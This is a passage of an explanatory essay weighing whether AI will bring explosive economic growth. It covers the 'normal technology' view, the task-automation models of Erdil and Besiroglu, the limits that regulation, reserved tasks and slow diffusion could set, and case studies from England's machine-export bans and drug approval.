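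Kapoor and Narayanan expect diffusion to be slowest where errors are dangerous. According to an American Medical Association survey that the guide cites, most doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who hands a decision to a chatbot risks a malpractice suit and a breach of professional codes. In their post *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that whether AI could replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society shouldn't and won't.

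Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI speeds up the parts of a job that limit how fast it gets done. Earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most jobs, and the slow parts tend to be slow because of regulation or other constraints AI can't change. In some fields, competition cancels the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft ten times as many motions, the judge has more to read and the case may end no sooner. In February 2026, they and Justin Curl applied the framework to law in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*.

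*AGI is not a milestone* answers "Maybe" to whether AI could eventually bring growth of 10% a year, a third of the explosive rate. It notes that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. The paper predicts that the weakest sector will limit growth in the long run. It also argues that laws and politics already stifle simple kinds of growth, such as building public infrastructure, so broad automation of mental work would need far greater changes.

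None of this requires AI to stop improving. In a May 2026 post on Google's claim that its AI agents had built an operating system, they and their co-authors wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The same month, they repeated their economic argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think most of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI that improved its own design would still run into them. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) similarly criticizes writers who treat very advanced AI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

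### What would count against the normal-technology view

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. That timescale is the part of their thesis that matters for growth, since few people would deny that organizations need time to adapt. One reader fairly asked what could refute the broader thesis if both slow and fast diffusion count as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it very weak, say that many readers find it almost tautological, and describe it as a prescription as much as a prediction.

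The clearest evidence against this view would be fast change where its proponents expect slow change. Suppose AI came to read scans as well as radiologists do, and within four years most hospitals had rewritten their procedures and most states their licensing laws. One such case would prove little. The same sequence in medicine, law and construction within a decade would be hard to reconcile with the view, and several years of 10% growth in a rich country during the 2030s would refute it. Its proponents themselves say that impressive new models would not count against it. Nor would a rush of people trying a chatbot, because proponents distinguish access to a tool from changes in how people work.

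Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that evolution on the savanna put no pressure on humans to forecast well, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that better AI would help human forecasters too.

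Whoever is right, the two predictions are weak evidence about growth, because even if AI became an excellent forecaster, hospitals, ministries and firms would still have to decide whether to act on its forecasts.

They also made a prediction that is easier to check, that the world in 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. Thompson granted in May 2026 that the economy had so far behaved as they would expect, with average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. This is evidence against people who expected an economic upheaval by then, but only weak evidence against Besiroglu, who expected the bulk of AI automation around the middle of the century.

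Alexander disagrees with them mainly about AI that improves itself. They barely discussed it in the original essay because they think the obstacles lie elsewhere. In a footnote to the guide, however, they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves self-improving AI. They therefore seem less sure than the main text implies that such an AI could not get around the obstacles.

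Many of the other critics attack the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and is terrified by how different AI may be from normal technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions, and argues that little about that future is normal. Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because of its dangers, which even its developers cannot foresee. All three objections are compatible with growth of 3% a year.

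In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a criminal who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for any organization to adapt. The same is partly true of a new company, which can build itself around AI from the first day and has no old procedures to change. But it still needs customers, electricity and, in many trades, a licence, so it avoids only some of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

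### Institutions and living standards

Hammond objects to the growth models themselves because they rely on adding ever more machines and AI workers. He argues in his Foundation for American Innovation essay that long-run living standards depend mainly on technology and institutions, and much less on how much labour and capital a country has. Economists measure the combined effect of technology and institutions as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

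His most vivid evidence comes from migration. When people move from a poor country to the United States, their wages immediately close at least 40% of the gap with native workers' wages. The migrants have the same skills as before, so something about the place must make them more productive.

Migrants' gains need not come from institutions, because migrants also gain the use of more machines, roads and buildings, which are accumulated inputs. The gap closes by only 40%, so differences in schooling and skill could explain much of the rest. Hammond quotes the economist David Deming's complaint that leading studies' estimates of how much human capital, meaning people's skills and education, explains income differences between countries range from 0 to 100%. Hammond uses this to question the growth models, but it also makes his own ranking of the causes uncertain.

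Hammond says that in the long run accumulating inputs can raise total output but not output per person. This makes sense when the extra workers are people, because a country that doubles its workers and machines doubles its output but has twice as many people to share it. AI might change this. If the extra workers are AI systems, output doubles and the number of people stays the same, so output per person doubles even with no improvement in technology or institutions.

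Hammond's argument that the returns to accumulation will fall is stronger. He expects the long-run return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu set at 0.32, to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it did, growth would accelerate only if the exponent β exceeded 1, rather than 0.68, and any important fixed input, such as land, would tend to keep β below 1. But he does not estimate how fast the return would fall, and the 0.32 figure already allows for ideas getting harder to find.

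He also relies on the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that productivity rises by about the same amount each year rather than the same percentage. Occasionally a new general-purpose technology makes the yearly amount larger. In the United States this has happened once in 130 years, around 1930, after factories and homes had widely adopted electricity. If AI had a similar effect, the growth rate would jump and then decline as the economy grew. For example, if the yearly gain rose tenfold, from 2% to 20% of today's income, income would triple in ten years. But growth would by then be less than 7% a year, and after twenty years it would be 4%.

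Philippon's finding that productivity rises by equal yearly gains, with a single break, is hard to reconcile with Clancy's evidence that output per person has grown by 2% a year for a century. At 2% a year, the yearly gains would have become about seven times as large. Under Philippon's pattern, the growth rate should have drifted down for most of that time. Philippon measures productivity and Clancy measures output per person, so each may be partly right, but a sceptic can't simply combine the two arguments.

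Finally, Hammond claims that institutions as now designed could not handle growth of 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in some years. Hammond answers that China started from a much lower base. He writes that a person in a car can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but that going from 60 to 600 in the same time could be deadly.

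Simple arithmetic supports Hammond's worry. An economy growing 30% a year almost triples in four years, so if a power station waited four years for its permit, the economy would by then need nearly three. Courts, land registries and tax offices could face a similar increase in work. However, Hammond does not measure how much work they could handle, and some growth, such as from better software, needs few permits.

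He concludes that anyone who predicts explosive growth is implicitly predicting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime. This applies to present institutions, so it rules out 30% growth only if those institutions neither adapt nor give way.

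## The case that institutions will delay explosive growth but not prevent it

Hammond's argument leaves open whether institutions would hold growth far below 30% a year or give way with so much money at stake. Erdil and Besiroglu expect institutions mostly to give way. They think regulation may well slow AI down but is unlikely to block explosive growth.

To prevent explosive growth, rules would have to hold across most of the world for several decades, while AI became cheaper to build and complying with the rules became more expensive. Rules that fell short of this would only delay explosive growth, though a long enough delay would still keep growth under 30% a year. The dispute is therefore partly about how long rules could delay explosive growth, and how long a delay would be needed to keep growth below that rate.

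### Three ways to restrain AI

Governments could limit large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. A model's performance depends heavily on its number of training examples and adjustable parameters, and increasing either takes more computing. Erdil and Besiroglu think this makes AI easier to regulate than it seemed a decade earlier. They expect limits on runs above roughly 10²⁷ operations to be enforceable for some time, because runs that large need many chips and a lot of electricity.

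The supply of those chips is also concentrated. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu points out that one company makes the lithography machines that print the circuits and essentially one company makes the chips. He considers limits on computing the most likely way for regulation to stop explosive growth. These limits would have to come before AI had shown its value, which he thinks is unlikely because convincing demonstrations already seemed close. Without such limits, he expects regulation to delay rapid growth by perhaps "multiple years".

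Governments could also ban AI from certain work or allow it only under human supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu give courtrooms and hospitals as examples. Such rules create reserved tasks, like the chest scans that the law keeps for a physician.

Finally, courts could interpret copyright law so broadly that developers lost much of their training data or could not profit from the models they built with it, which would discourage investment.

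Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such rules may be prudent, since a society can reasonably put safety ahead of growth. But they doubt whether enough countries would keep them for long enough to prevent explosive growth.

A single large country could undo the effort, as a simple calculation of the author's own shows. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output allowed AI everywhere and grew by 40% a year, while the others obeyed the rules and grew by 3%. World growth would start at about 12% and rise as the fast country's share of the world economy grew. After seven years, that country would produce almost three-quarters of world output, and world growth would pass 30%. The example assumes that the fast country could get the chips and raw materials it needed from countries that disapproved, and that its goods did not become much cheaper as it produced more of them.

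A company would slow down without a treaty if its AI systems often caused unintended damage, because using them would lose it money. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as an open question, and add that large, visible failures could frighten people into supporting regulation. A later section covers actual laws and pauses, including those of 2026.

### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Many countries have regulated nuclear power until hardly anyone builds it, and people often cite this as evidence that governments can stop a valuable technology. Besiroglu argues in the Hear This Idea interview that the comparison with AI fails because energy is too small a part of the economy. Payments for energy are about 5% of the world's spending on inputs, against 65 to 70% for labour. Demand for energy also responds weakly to price, so if the price halves, people use less than twice as much and total spending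 on energy falls. A country therefore loses much less by giving up cheap nuclear power than by giving up cheap labour from AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control. Governments cooperate to limit nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have still spread because they give a country such a large advantage over those without them. Advanced AI might bring a similar military advantage and a huge economic gain.

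The comparison with weapons supports this case less than it first appears to. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, some eighty years after the first test. If imperfect control slowed the spread of AI that much, growth might never become explosive. But companies and consumers would press for access to AI, which they do not do for nuclear weapons, and adoption by a few large economies would be enough to raise world growth.

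The total gain from AI is also a poor guide to many of the decisions that regulators make. A medical board will decide whether a machine may sign off a chest scan, which is worth far less to an economy than cheap energy, rather than whether to automate 65 to 70% of the world's costs. If regulators decide one occupation at a time, each restriction may seem like a modest loss that a country can live with, as with nuclear power, even if the restrictions together hold back an enormous gain. Besiroglu's argument fits a limit on training, which would block everything at once, much better than it fits Clancy's many small obstacles.

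### England's ban on exporting machines

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that there are few historical tests, because few technologies could have raised output tenfold. Their closest case is England's attempt to stop the export of Industrial Revolution machines.

Parliament had long restricted the emigration of skilled workers, and it tightened the rules as the new machines appeared. Several statutes of the 1770s and 1780s covered textile equipment. Acts of 1785 and 1786 covered the metal trades, and the 1786 act also banned exports of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. In 1799 Parliament extended the law against luring workers abroad to cover coal miners. According to Besiroglu, six government departments took part in the effort.

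People evaded the rules from the start. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) traced the policy from 1780 to 1843 through the records of the Board of Trade, which did much of the coordinating. He found that the policy became increasingly contradictory and "incapable of enforcement", despite the officials' ingenuity. One emigrant he quotes, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he replied with a line from a satirical poem, to the effect that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

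The lists of forbidden goods also had gaps. Besiroglu notes that they covered textile machines but not the machine tools used to build them, so foreigners could buy the tools and make the machines themselves. Many English industrialists objected that the policy shrank their market and would push other countries to develop their own machines, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

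Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its technology. The smuggling shows that the bans were porous, but it doesn't show how fast the machines would have spread without them. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820, attributes the timing of the transfer to an interplay of markets, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to encourage or discourage it, including the bans.

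### Why the machines still spread slowly

However much the bans contributed, the machines spread very slowly. Industrialization began in Belgium by the 1820s, in France after 1830 and in Germany only after 1850, although all three are close to England.

Adoption took much longer elsewhere. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) estimates an average lag of 42 years between the invention of 25 major technologies of the past two centuries and their arrival across 139 countries, with the early technologies slowest. Their earlier slides, *Technology and Productivity Dynamics*, put the average lag at 119 years for mechanical spindles, 121 for steam and motor ships and 74 for rail freight. Using the later version of the paper, a 2018 Marginal Revolution post of the same title reports 130 years for spindles and 110 for ships. The estimates come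 from fitting a model to usage curves, so a difference of about ten years is not surprising.

The export bans cannot explain lags like these. Comin and Mestieri date the spindle to 1779, and a lag of 119 years from then ends in 1898, more than half a century after Parliament lifted the last ban. Something else kept the machines from spreading when anyone could legally buy them.

Know-how was probably one reason. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese lacked words for many of the new techniques until the government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations on a large scale. Manufactured goods then tripled as a share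 of Japan's exports between 1883 and 1896, and exports grew fastest in the industries to which British patents were most relevant. In other poor regions, which lacked the books, exports from those industries did not grow faster than the rest.

This evidence weakens the claim that a technology's value is enough to make it spread, because spinning machines were worth a great deal and many governments wanted them. But the obstacle that Juhász and colleagues found should matter less for AI. A mill owner who imported a spinning frame often needed an English mechanic to get it running, whereas a copy of an AI model has the same skills as the original.

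Diffusion also depends on how intensively a country uses a technology after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, the lags in adoption between rich and poor countries narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology widened. After adjusting for income, non-Western countries used a technology about half as much as Western ones did. Together, the two trends account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between these groups since 1820. A country could therefore get advanced AI very early and still gain little from it for decades.

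The English analogy has a further limit, which Besiroglu half acknowledges when he calls the motive protectionist. The bans were meant to keep growth in England, and they left manufacturers free to use the machines at home. The bans' failure is therefore some evidence about whether a country can deny AI to its rivals, but little evidence about whether it can keep AI out of its own hospitals. Workers could evade the bans by taking memorised designs abroad, but there is no similar way to get a medical licence for a machine.

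### Whether limits on training could hold

Restrictions on training get harder to enforce because developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2020 estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision halved every 16 months, and their own 2022 estimate, with a wide margin of error, that it halved every nine months. In 2024 Besiroglu put the halving time at about eight months. The price of computing hardware has also been halving roughly every two and a half years.

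Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by about 55% a year on the slowest of the three estimates and about 70% on the nine-month one. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu used 60% and concluded that most hobbyists would be able to afford in 2033 the runs that only the largest technology companies could afford in 2023. His arithmetic is roughly right. At the hardware prices in the Erdil and Besiroglu paper, a run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $500 million. After ten years of 60% annual declines, an equally good model would cost about $52,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but little for a small company. The Hear This Idea interviewer mentions an even faster decline: the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just spent about $20 to train the equivalent of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that had originally cost something like $50,000.

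To keep a given capability out of reach, regulators would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power and inspect ever smaller computers. Erdil and Besiroglu think the human brain poses the greatest difficulty for this approach. A child learns with far less data and energy than today's models use, so in principle a machine could too. Enforcing a limit that low would take a kind of surveillance no state has attempted.

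These rates also give a rough length for the delay if a government fixes the limit and never lowers it. The figures here are the author's own arithmetic. Suppose AI able to do most human work would need ten times as much computing as the law allows. Better algorithms would close that gap in two and a half years if the computing needed halves every nine months, and in four and a half years if it halves every 16 months. If such AI needed a thousand times the legal limit, closing the gap would take seven to thirteen years. These estimates are consistent with Besiroglu's "multiple years".

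A limit would cause a longer delay than this if developers would otherwise have kept increasing the size of training runs. Clancy and Besiroglu report that the computing used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. If that continued and algorithms became twice as efficient every nine months, about 60% of the progress would come from larger runs and 40% from better algorithms. Ten years of progress would then take 25 years if the size of runs were frozen. Developers cannot keep doubling their spending indefinitely, so the delay would probably be shorter. But a limit might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers test new ideas on large computers.

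None of these estimates is newer than 2024. A fixed limit on training would fail sooner if algorithms have improved faster since then, and last longer if progress has come to depend more on very expensive runs. Either way, it would fail sooner if developers published their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model learned in training. Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose weights are public, and a limit on training doesn't prevent that.

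However, the difficulty of detecting small training runs matters less for growth than for safety. A dangerous model in one laboratory could do harm, but it couldn't raise world output by 30%. That would take a huge number of AI workers, all of which need hardware to run on. Besiroglu estimates that a human brain has roughly the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that cost about $30,000 when he and Erdil wrote. On that estimate, an AI workforce of 100 million would need about 100 million such chips, or fewer if software improved. The data centres to house them would be impossible to hide, as would the products they helped to make. A government that failed to find a secret training run could still see explosive growth coming and act on it, so the case against lasting restraint depends mostly on whether governments would want to.

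### What the reserved tasks would cost

Rules that reserve certain work for humans are easier to enforce, because the people and institutions involved, for example a doctor, a patient and a court, are all in the same country. Their effect on growth depends on how much output can rise while people still do the reserved share f of all tasks.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the economy as a long list of tasks. If Iᵢ is the amount of work that goes into task i, output is

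Y = A · (average of Iᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one task can substitute for another. If ρ is 1, only the total amount of work matters. If ρ is negative, the tasks are complementary, and they become more so as ρ falls.

When ρ is −1 and A is 1, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/Iᵢ across tasks. With ten tasks and ten workers on each, that average is 1/10, so output is 10. If machines then do nine of the tasks in almost unlimited quantity, 1/Iᵢ is practically zero for those nine. The tenth task still contributes 1/10, so the average over all ten is 1/100 and output rises tenfold to 100. If the 90 displaced workers then join the ten on the last task, its 1/Iᵢ falls to 1/100, the average falls to 1/1,000, and output reaches 1,000, a hundred times its starting level.

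In general, output rises by a factor of f^(1/ρ) if the displaced workers cannot move into the reserved tasks, and by f^((1−ρ)/ρ) if they can. The second factor is 1/f times the first, because moving all workers into a share f of the tasks puts 1/f times as many people on each.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive both formulas, but they use the smaller factor only as a lower limit when discussing customers who insist on human service. The smaller factor also applies if licensing keeps displaced workers, such as the paralegal in the previous section, out of the reserved work.

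The table shows how long each gain would have to take, spread evenly, for growth to stay under 30% a year. Applying the smaller formula to licensing and converting the gains into years are the author's own calculations, with ρ set to −1 throughout.

| Share of tasks reserved (f) | Rise in output if workers can move | Years to stay under 30% | Rise if licensing stops them | Years to stay under 30% |
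|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100-fold | 18 | 10-fold | 9 |
| 25% | 16-fold | 11 | 4-fold | 5 |
| 50% | 4-fold | 5 | 2-fold | 3 |

With stricter rules, adoption doesn't have to be as slow to keep growth below the threshold. If the law reserves a tenth of all tasks for people and anyone may take them up, adoption has to take 18 years. If it reserves a quarter and licensing keeps newcomers out, five years is enough. Reserved tasks and slow adoption therefore reinforce each other, so judging each obstacle separately, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, can understate their combined effect.

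### Why an even pace is unlikely

The table favours the sceptics in one respect, because it assumes that output rises by the same percentage every year. Erdil and Besiroglu show that it probably wouldn't. If machines take over the same number of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, because each newly automated task frees workers to concentrate on fewer remaining tasks.

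The required delays are then much longer. With a tenth of tasks reserved and workers free to move, automation would have to take about 64 years to keep growth under 30% even in the final year. That minimum falls to 21 years with a quarter of tasks reserved and seven with half. If licensing stops workers from moving, the three figures are about 30, ten and three years. These are again the author's own calculations.

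Erdil and Besiroglu think that even a slow transition, from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation, would take no more than 30 to 40 years. Whether growth becomes explosive in that time depends on how much work the law reserves for people. If it reserves a tenth and workers can move between jobs, growth becomes explosive towards the end, though perhaps only for a few years. Clancy and Besiroglu would not count growth as explosive if it lasted less than a decade. If the law reserves a quarter, growth would stay below the explosive threshold throughout a 30-year transition.

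Nobody knows which share is realistic, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that they have no good evidence on f. They think 5 to 10% is realistic for tasks that people would value only from another human, but that is a guess about preferences and does not cover licensing or liability. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that if the difficulty of making AI reliable kept 25% of tasks for humans, and ρ were about −2, this could quite plausibly block explosive growth. Later they use the same two numbers to argue that output would still rise about tenfold, which would be explosive if it happened in less than a decade. The formula gives an eightfold rise, which would have to happen within about eight years to be explosive.

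The value of ρ matters as much as f. Erdil and Besiroglu report that studies of how easily American firms replace labour with capital imply a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14, so −1 is near the pessimistic end. With a tenth of tasks reserved and workers free to move, output would rise more than 3,000-fold if ρ were −0.4, and the rise would have to take at least 31 years to keep growth under the threshold. If ρ were −2, output would rise 32-fold, and the rise would have to take at least 13 years.

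Estimates from ordinary firms may not apply to a legal requirement, though. A factory short of welders can buy a better machine, but a clinic can't replace a legally required physician's signature with any number of perfect scans. In the extreme case where tasks can't substitute for one another, output rises only by a factor of 1/f, as in Clancy's assembly line from the previous section, and if workers also can't move between tasks, it doesn't rise at all. That extreme is too strict for a whole economy, because people who can't get more medical care can spend their money on something else.

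The formula also overstates the gain because it assumes machines can do unlimited amounts of the automated work. If AI raised the effort on every task only tenfold, output could rise no more than tenfold, even if no tasks were reserved for humans. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few for the larger numbers here. Chip factories would have to expand enormously first, which takes time with or without regulation.

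### The growing cost of keeping the rules

The same model supports the view that rules would not last. With ρ at −1 and workers free to move, letting machines take over 5% of tasks raises output by about 11% when people do every task. When people do only 10% of tasks, letting machines take another 5% of the original total quadruples output. A rule that blocks little output today could therefore block much more later. England's bans became harder to defend in a similar way, as its machine makers saw the foreign orders they were losing.

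But the gain from repeal and the incentive to prevent it would both grow. In the model, automated goods become nearly free, so almost all income goes to whoever does the reserved tasks. If licensing keeps newcomers out, the few licence holders become very rich. They would have more to lose from repeal than any profession has today, and more money to spend on preventing it. Everybody else would have a strong reason to oppose them, and the model does not predict who would win.

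Clancy raises a different objection in his debate with Besiroglu. The argument that governments will give way assumes that AI will be powerful enough to make resistance very costly. If AI turns out weaker, perhaps because data are hard to collect or robots are clumsy, governments will face less pressure to change the rules. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation may face less opposition if AI brings smaller gains than the models predict, so the obstacles to explosive growth are likely to be serious together or trivial together. They therefore warn against adding up the chances of each obstacle as if they were independent. Overall, given AI that can do most or all tasks, they call any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low, which puts them at odds with Clancy.

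They also ask whether governments have often blocked, for several decades, an innovation that could have raised a rich country's output tenfold, since the answer would help settle the matter. They know of no compelling example. But they also think hardly any innovation has had that much potential, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that governments would fail to block AI.

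## Whether AI would reform, bypass or break institutions

Erdil and Besiroglu expect institutions to yield because so much money is at stake, but their critics doubt this. Both sides treat AI mainly as an outside pressure, but people could also use it to change institutions directly. In the hypothetical hospital, an AI system might rewrite the scanning procedure in an afternoon, so that the committee only has to vote on it. A new company might instead open an AI clinic in a country with no licensing law. Or the owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to decide what the licensing law requires. The evidence is best for reform, because some regulators already use AI.

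### Faster officials

Drug approval is a useful case because companies and regulators record how long each step takes. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to an industry estimate in Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reposted news report. The regulator's decision takes up little of that time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has six to ten months to decide once a company applies, Reuters reported in 2025.

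In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that reads, writes and summarizes. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said it had cut one reviewer's task from two to three days to six minutes, R&D World reported. But Makary was promoting the tool, and the speed of a single task is a poor guide to how fast the agency decides a whole application. Some employees interviewed for *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) found Elsa accurate and helpful. Others said it could give wrong answers, and reviewers who can't trust a summary still have to read the document.

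Even a perfect AI assistant for FDA reviewers would save little time overall. If the FDA decided every application on the day it arrived, the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug would shrink by only 3 to 8%.

Drug companies report larger time savings in the laboratory. Novo Nordisk says designing, making and testing a new molecule used to take about eight rounds of eight weeks each, and now takes three rounds of four weeks. If the rounds follow one another, that is 12 weeks instead of 64. Sanofi says its AI-based analysis saved at least a year on an asthma drug by letting it skip a study for choosing the dose. These are the companies' own figures, and each saving is about one year of the 10 to 15 it takes to develop a drug. The number of AI-enabled drugs in clinical testing has risen slowly, from about 117 to 129 in the eight months to March 2026.

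Drug trials in people take years, while some AI simulations of a trial take a month or less, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. One start-up, BioinvestGPT, shared predictions for several trials before the results came out and has so far been right about five of six. The record is promising but short, since coin tosses would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

Simulations could bring more new drugs without making any trial shorter. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing, and regulators approve only about 12% of drug candidates. If simulations let companies drop enough failures before trials to double that share, the same spending would produce twice as many drugs. This may matter more for growth than shorter trials would. A ten-year trial delays the first drugs by ten years, but it doesn't limit how many arrive each year after that, as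 long as companies can run enough trials at once. The delay does more harm where researchers need the result of one trial to design the next. Regulators still require large human trials, although US health officials announced measures in autumn 2026 that one of them said could help create a path for predictive AI.

A change of procedure has cut review time much more than these uses of AI have. In October 2026 the European Medicines Agency cleared daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that almost doubles survival compared with current treatments, 100 days after the company applied. The usual time is 11 to 14 months, according to El Español's *Cómo aprobar un fármaco en 100 días* (2026). Normally the agency waits for all the trial data, and it often pauses its review for three to six months while the company answers questions. This time the company submitted data as they became available,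 a method the agency had used for Covid-19 vaccines. The FDA approved the same drug in 35 days.

This supports Besiroglu's view that regulators will move when the gain is large enough. But the officials were dealing with one exceptional drug, and they can't give every application priority. Patients in Europe also wait longer than the 100 days. The European Commission takes another 67 days on average to authorize sales, and the industry says the biggest delays come later, while companies and governments negotiate prices and public funding.

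AI could do some of the reading that missing staff would have done, but an agency short of staff may be slow to reorganize its work around AI. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In July, turnover among its leaders had already made the pace of its AI plans uncertain (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In September it created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, while four other senior officials held their posts only on an acting basis (BioSpace, *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*). The agency has also proposed a pilot programme for AI in early clinical trials, and companies and academics have asked it for specific goals and measures (RAPS, *FDA asked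 to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*).

AI would probably also speed up paperwork in planning offices and courts more than it would shorten the waiting. It could draft the environmental assessment for a new power line in a day, but an ecologist may still have to wait until spring to survey nesting birds, the public will have a set period to comment, and opponents can sue. If opponents use AI too, planning offices may receive many more objections, and judges more motions.

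Changing the rules takes agreement, and it isn't clear that AI would make agreement easier to reach. Clancy expects governments to eventually update their regulations for advanced AI, but through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking".

### Moving to friendlier rules

A company that can't wait for reform may go where the rules are lighter. According to *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), American clinical trials continue to lose ground to China. The US health department has responded with a plan called Operation Trialblazer, but some of the delays will remain, according to the article's headline. El Español presents Europe's quick review of daraxonrasib as an attempt to stay competitive with the FDA, at a time when low European prices and slow access could influence where companies launch their drugs. Competition between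 countries can therefore lead to reform even if few companies leave.

Moving works only for some activities. A company can train an AI model or build a factory abroad and sell the results at home. It can test a drug in China, but it needs the FDA's approval to sell it in the United States. A surgeon, however, has to operate where the patient is, and a builder has to build where the house will stand. If AI greatly lowered the price of everything that could move, people would spend a growing share of their money on the services that stayed under local law, and growth would slow for the reason Clancy gives.

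A government can also offer lighter rules in one part of its territory, as China did when it set up a special economic zone in Shenzhen in 1980. The effect of such a zone on world growth depends on its size. Suppose a place with 0.5% of world output, roughly Singapore's share, allowed AI everywhere and grew by 40% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. It would take about 14 years to reach a quarter of world output, and another seven to push world growth above 30%. Long before then it would run short of land and electricity, and it would depend on other countries to sell it materials and buy its products. A small zone would therefore probably affect growth mainly by giving larger countries an example to copy.

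Countries compete on taxes as well as rules. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho points out that an AI company could place its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, leaving little profit in high-tax countries. He warns that this could lead to a race to the bottom in taxation. Governments that lost revenue would have less to spend on the courts and agencies that a fast-growing economy would need.

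A new firm can avoid an older firm's committees without leaving the country. Carvalho quotes a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, in which an AI system would get $100,000 and about three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result. In 2023 Suleyman thought it quite likely that AI could do most of this by 2028. A firm run this way would need few employees, so one with a small advantage over its rivals could expand very quickly.

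Such firms could replace slow incumbents only if the law let them do the work and customers were free to switch. Some employees already get around their employer's rules by using unapproved AI tools, but a new clinic can't get around a licensing law that way.

Anthropic, a newcomer to the drug industry, has opened its own laboratory to speed up drug discovery. Some scientists at established drug companies say their decades of experience and data give them an advantage. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly responded to claims that AI could cure all disease by saying it would be great for the newcomers to cure one first. Anthropic will have to put its molecules through the same trials as the established companies do, however good the molecules are.

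New firms would also depend on their AI suppliers. Carvalho warns that once a company has cut its staff and rebuilt its work around AI, the supplier can raise the price and take much of the gain. The company could refuse the increase only if another supplier offered an equally good model.

### Influence over the people who make the rules

Besiroglu suggests that AI could also change who has political power. If AI does most work cheaply, labour may lose nearly all its value, and workers could no longer pressure a government by striking. Their protests would matter less too, because AI could help suppress them and companies can put data centres far from cities, where sabotage is harder. The people who gain from AI could then play a major part in writing its regulations. Besiroglu calls this very unfortunate, and says it's hard to be confident about regulation either way.

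Carvalho cites research which found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest and that the purchases reduced it.

AI might also give its owners influence by persuading voters, even if workers kept their bargaining power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November) reports four experiments on persuasion, in which 6,923 people held a total of 18,978 text conversations.

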